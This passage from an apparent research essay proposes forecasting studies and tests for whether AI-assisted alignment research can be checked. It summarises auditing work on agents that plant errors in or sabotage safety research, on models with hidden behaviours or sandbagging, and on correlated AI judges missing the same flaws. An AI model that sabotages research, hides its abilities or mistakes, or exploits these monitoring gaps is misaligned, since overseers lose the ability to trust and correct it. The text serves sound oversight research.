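Another pair might not think in these five steps. For such cases, *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization* suggests borrowing the structure of another person's reasoning, putting your own probabilities into it and seeing what results. Each participant should also break down the chance of failure by listing what would have to go wrong for a scheming AI to get through. This would guard against the problem of opposite defaults, which one participant in the 2023 collaboration pointed out. If the totals from a participant's two breakdowns disagree, they should resolve the difference before arguing with anyone else.

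### Finding questions with conditional trees

For the third step, the organisers could use conditional trees, a method the Forecasting Research Institute developed for finding informative short-run questions. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would each make some final outcome more or less likely. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of catching a disease. Learning that someone has been vaccinated halves the estimated chance that they will catch it, and then learning that they have been exposed multiplies the chance by 3.5. An estimate of 10% would fall to 5% and then rise to 17.5%.

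The institute tried the method on the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100. Its researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Each person estimated the risk, then named events that would considerably change their estimate and had at least a 10% chance of happening. The researchers offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions. They turned the answers into 75 questions with precise conditions, which eight superforecasters rated.

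McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of these questions with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting sites. Nine of the 13 had a higher VOI than every popular question. Among questions that would have an answer by 2030, those from the interviews were nine times as informative on average. The best one, about AI causing large-scale deaths followed by an ineffective response, had 6.3% of the maximum VOI, compared with 0.28% for the best popular question, which was about the success of superalignment.

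Popular questions are a weak baseline, because forecasting sites do not choose questions for this kind of informativeness. All eight raters put the risk below 1%, and the experts in the study valued questions about alignment more than the superforecasters did. The low score for superalignment is therefore weak evidence of how alignment researchers would rate questions on bootstrapping.

In the study, colleagues who knew the experts' views well chose questions on their behalf to save them time, but the experts did not find these questions more informative than the others. Ratings that took about a minute per question were also weak predictors of ratings that took about 20 minutes. A study of bootstrapping should therefore have the optimists and pessimists rate the questions themselves, and give them enough time to do it. McCaslin and colleagues recommend writing only one or two questions per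 interview, because writing 75 took a lot of work.

Their survey software also asked people to revise incoherent answers. For example, someone might put the chance of catastrophe at 2%, but also say that an event has a 50% chance of happening and would raise their estimate to 10% if it did.

Some good questions, such as whether a flaw in a paper was serious, can't be settled by an official source. *AI safety forecasting questions*, a 2023 collection, proposes a "resolution council" to judge such cases. In a bootstrapping study, each side could appoint half of the council. Before the final ratings, the participants could exchange their reasons anonymously, as in a Delphi study. The organisers could also invite outside forecasts, as the conditional trees study's organisers did when they put its ultimate question and four of its best indicators on Metaculus, a public forecasting site.

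Even a good search may not find a decisive question. As the Forecasting Research Institute points out, if a single question could greatly reduce a large disagreement between two people, they would probably disagree less already. Suppose an experiment would bring the optimist and the pessimist into complete agreement, at 90% after one result and at 10% after the other. For the optimist to be at 80% today and the pessimist at 20%, the optimist must give the first result an 87.5% chance and the pessimist 12.5%. They would have to disagree more about the experiment than about bootstrapping, but in the 2022 tournament people with very different long-run views mostly made similar short-run forecasts.

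### Five candidate tests

The interviews might produce better ideas, but these five tests would be a reasonable start.

| Test | Outcome to measure | Point of dispute |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers look for errors planted in AI-written alignment papers | Share of serious errors found, and share of sound papers wrongly faulted | Whether people can check the research |
| Developers try alignment methods found by AI on production models | Share of the original improvement that remains | Whether AI is useful before it is dangerous |
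| Teams using different model families audit a model with a known hidden flaw | How often each team finds the flaw, and how often they all miss it | Whether errors accumulate or get corrected |
| Experts rank pieces of conceptual research | How closely their rankings agree | Whether people can check the research |
| Companies report how they use their AI labour | Share spent on alignment | Whether companies will spend the labour |

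Bowkis and colleagues propose a version of the first test, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with AI assistance, tries to catch them. Existing results depend heavily on the kind of error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues planted 357 errors in 30 real papers, including flipped signs, inconsistent numbers and misreported sources. The best AI reviewer found 81% of the errors in the machine-learning papers. *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research* (Shenoy, Zang and colleagues, 2026) reports much lower rates for AI safety experiments that a researcher deliberately sabotaged. Human auditors with AI assistance fully identified 17% of the flaws, and the best AI auditor 32%.

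An optimist could cite the first study and a pessimist could cite the second, but neither covers honest errors of judgement, which Bowkis and colleagues fear most. The organisers could collect real mistakes that research agents made and someone later caught, then put them back into otherwise sound papers. Both sides would agree beforehand on which mistakes were serious. They would also have to settle which tools the reviewers use, because three leading models in the study by Zubeldia and colleagues differed by about 50 percentage points even with the same instructions. Reviewers should also see some sound papers, so that nobody can do well by finding fault with everything.

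The second test would extend the trial in which Anthropic tried one AI-found method on a production model and saw no clear gain. Testing one method isn't enough to estimate how often such methods transfer. A developer could take 20 methods that worked on small models, ten from agents and ten from people, and apply each to a production model. If a method reduced deception by 40 percentage points in the small model and by 10 in the large one, a quarter of the improvement would remain. The human methods provide a comparison, since their effects may shrink just as much. The developer should measure the effects again after extensive reinforcement learning, a step missing from the August 2026 experiments.

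The third test is an auditing game, in which one team secretly gives a model a flaw and another team tries to find it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. With ten guesses per attempt, an investigator agent identified the behaviour in 35.5% of attempts when it could only chat with the models, and in 58.0% when it had the most helpful tool. Human teams can also struggle. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) describe a UK AI Security Institute game about models that hide their abilities, in which the investigators correctly classified one in five models at first and two in five later.

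Sheshadri and colleagues used one model, Claude Haiku 4.5, for all their investigations, so they could not tell whether another company's model would have found what it missed. Related evidence is discouraging. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT, Claude and Grok models choose the better of two answers. Each was right more than 90% of the time, but they made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. For n judges whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the effective number of independent judges is:

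n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

The correlation was 0.56, so the three models counted as only 3 / (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4 judges. Leading models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) reports a slightly more encouraging result for open-weight models, where pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 on one measure. By the same formula, a pair would count as 1.6 judges instead of 1.5. When several AI auditors agree, their verdict may therefore be only slightly stronger evidence than one auditor's. In the proposed test, the organisers would know the flaw, so they could count how often all the teams missed it.

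For the fourth test, experts from both sides would rank perhaps 20 pieces of conceptual alignment research they had not read. The organisers would calculate the correlation between each pair of rankings, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Low agreement would support the pessimists' view that nobody can reliably judge such work. High agreement would be weaker evidence for the optimists, because experts can share a mistake. The set should therefore include a few papers with serious flaws that only the organisers know about.

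The experts could then watch AI debates about the papers and rank the papers again. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) tested debate on 68 people with either mainstream or sceptical views about COVID-19 in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. Participants judged claims correctly 70.1% of the time after two AIs had argued opposite sides, up from 63.2% beforehand. After hearing from a single AI, which argued for the true side only half the time, they were right 60.0% of the time. Debate's advantage over a single AI was 15.2 percentage points for people with mainstream views, but only 4.7 points for sceptics, a difference that could be due to chance. The claims had answers in the scientific literature, so the result is only weak evidence that debate would help with conceptual research, but the experiment shows how to test debate on people who start out disagreeing.

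The fifth test requires disclosure more than experiment. Each company would report what share of the computing power its AI agents used for research went to alignment research, and an outside group could check the figure. METR's *Updates* page lists a November 2026 review of the claims about automated research in Anthropic's latest risk report, so a suitable process may already exist. Agreeing on a definition of alignment research would be harder. Training a model not to cheat on coding tasks is alignment research, for example, but it also improves a product. Companies could publish a narrow figure and a broad one, and each participant would have to say in advance which they would respond to.

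### One test worked through

Suppose the organisers choose the first test. The reviewers are alignment researchers with AI assistance, and only errors that could change a safety assessment count. All figures in this example are invented. The optimist starts at 80% and the pessimist at 20%, and they complete the fourth step as follows.

| Share of serious errors found | Optimist's chance of this result | Pessimist's chance of this result | Optimist's later credence | Pessimist's later credence | Gap afterwards |
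|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 40% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 40 points |
| 30% to 69% | 40% | 40% | 80% | 20% | 60 points |
| Under 30% | 20% | 50% | 60% | 14% | 46 points |

The answers are coherent because the weighted average of each person's later credences equals their present credence. For the optimist, 0.4 × 90% + 0.4 × 80% + 0.2 × 60% = 80%.

If the reviewers find at least 70% of the errors, the gap falls by 20 points, mostly because the pessimist becomes more hopeful. If they find fewer than 30%, it falls by 14 points, mostly because the optimist becomes less hopeful. A result between those thresholds changes neither person's estimate. Combining their odds as the 2023 organisers did gives an expected gap of about 51 points, down from 60. The VOI is 7% of the maximum for the optimist and 6% for the pessimist, and the VOD is 24% of the original disagreement.

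That is far better than the strongest question in the 2023 study, which achieved about 5% for the median pair. Real optimists and pessimists would probably change their views less than this invented pair, but a question about checking research is much closer to their dispute than any question in that study.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been exploring a further measure, "counterpart credences", which is how far one side's credence would move if the other side's odds on the test were right. On average, the pessimist's credence will rise to 31% if the optimist's odds are right, and the optimist's will fall to 71% if the pessimist's are.

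Both people give the middling result a 40% chance and would learn nothing from it, which is a weakness of this design. The institute's question writers often adjusted a threshold when one answer looked too likely. The organisers could instead report a separate rate for each kind of error, because reviewers might catch nearly all the coding mistakes but hardly any of the unjustified conclusions.

In the fifth step, they would compare the test with the other four, taking cost into account. VOD alone would be a poor guide, because if a result lowered both people's credence by 15 points, they would disagree as much as before even though both had learned something that matters to a developer. The organisers should pay for some tests with a high VOI for both sides, even if the expected convergence is small.

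### Whether the results would carry over

Pessimists could object that these tests involve today's models, while the dispute is about much more capable ones. Bowkis and colleagues make this point about alignment research in general. Participants can account for the objection in their answers. Suppose a pessimist would move from 20% to 50% after a high detection rate if they were sure the result applied to stronger models, but they see only a 30% chance that it does. They should then promise to move to 29% (0.3 × 50% + 0.7 × 20%), so the test would still be informative, though less so.

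The organisers could also test part of the dispute directly by measuring how well reviewers find errors in papers by successive generations of models. Bowkis and colleagues suggest using tasks that are easy for an expert to judge and hard for a non-expert, so that the expert can supply the correct answer. Reviewers with different levels of expertise would then look for the same errors. If the detection rate fell from 80% to 70% to 60% as the models improved, pessimists would have better grounds for expecting it to keep falling, while a steady rate would give optimists some support for expecting people and their AI assistants to keep up. Both sides could forecast the rate for the next generation, though the trend could still break if an AI suddenly learned to hide its mistakes.

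### Whether people would keep their promises

People may also fail to change their minds as they said they would. McCaslin and colleagues plan to check this for their forecasters starting in 2030, when the first answers are due, so for now their VOI figures describe only what people expect to learn. Kahneman's experience suggests that some people will find a reason to dismiss an unwelcome result.

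Other news can make it hard to tell whether someone has broken a promise to update their credence. This happened with the updates Christiano promised in writing about the Olympiad, which came due more than three years later. The organisers should therefore ask for each person's credence the day before a result and again a few days after. If the pessimist had promised to raise their credence by 30 points and raised it by 15, they would have made half the promised update. They might have a good reason, such as a flaw in the experiment, but they would have to publish it next to the original promise, and the arbiter could ask whether they would have accepted the same excuse from the other side.

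The organisers could put the same questions to a few dozen alignment researchers who had taken no side. If these observers changed their views, the study would have been worth doing even if none of the participants did.

### Whether probabilities are the right measure

A more basic objection is that credences hide how little anyone knows. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), argues that probability is better suited to randomness than to ignorance, and that uncertainty about AI catastrophe comes mostly from ignorance.

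Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides, one with a star and two blank. You might reasonably put the chance of rolling a star at one in three, the share among the sides you have seen. But you have evidence of a star on only one side in six, and this fraction is called Belief. Since you know only that two sides are blank, as many as four in six could have stars, and this fraction is called Plausibility. The difference between Belief and Plausibility is due to your ignorance of the three unseen sides.

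He suggests that experts report three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that an event will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. An expert who gives a probability of 25% could mean 0.25, 0.75 and 0, or 0.001, 0.003 and 0.996. In the first case, the expert thinks the evidence is complete and mostly against the event. In the second, the expert has almost no evidence, and what little there is weighs three to one against the event. Policymakers should treat these answers very differently.

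The same could be true of bootstrapping. Two pessimists may both give the plan a 20% chance of success, one because of a detailed argument for why it would fail and the other as a guess. The fourth step would reveal some of this difference, because a person who is mostly ignorant should usually expect good evidence to change their credence more. For example, the first pessimist might say that a successful test would move them to 22%, and the second might say 50%. But Lohn is right that giving a single number encourages false precision, and asking for later credences as well could produce several invented numbers instead of one.

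He recommends also asking how strong the evidence is for an outcome and, separately, how strong it is against it. The organisers could easily add these questions to the survey. They would still need to ask for probabilities, because they can't calculate VOI or VOD without them, and a developer deciding whether to deploy a model has to weigh the chance of disaster somehow. If most participants on both sides reported that they were largely ignorant, the 60-point gap would look more like a difference between guesses than a conflict between bodies of evidence, and a developer would have little reason to rely on either side's estimate.
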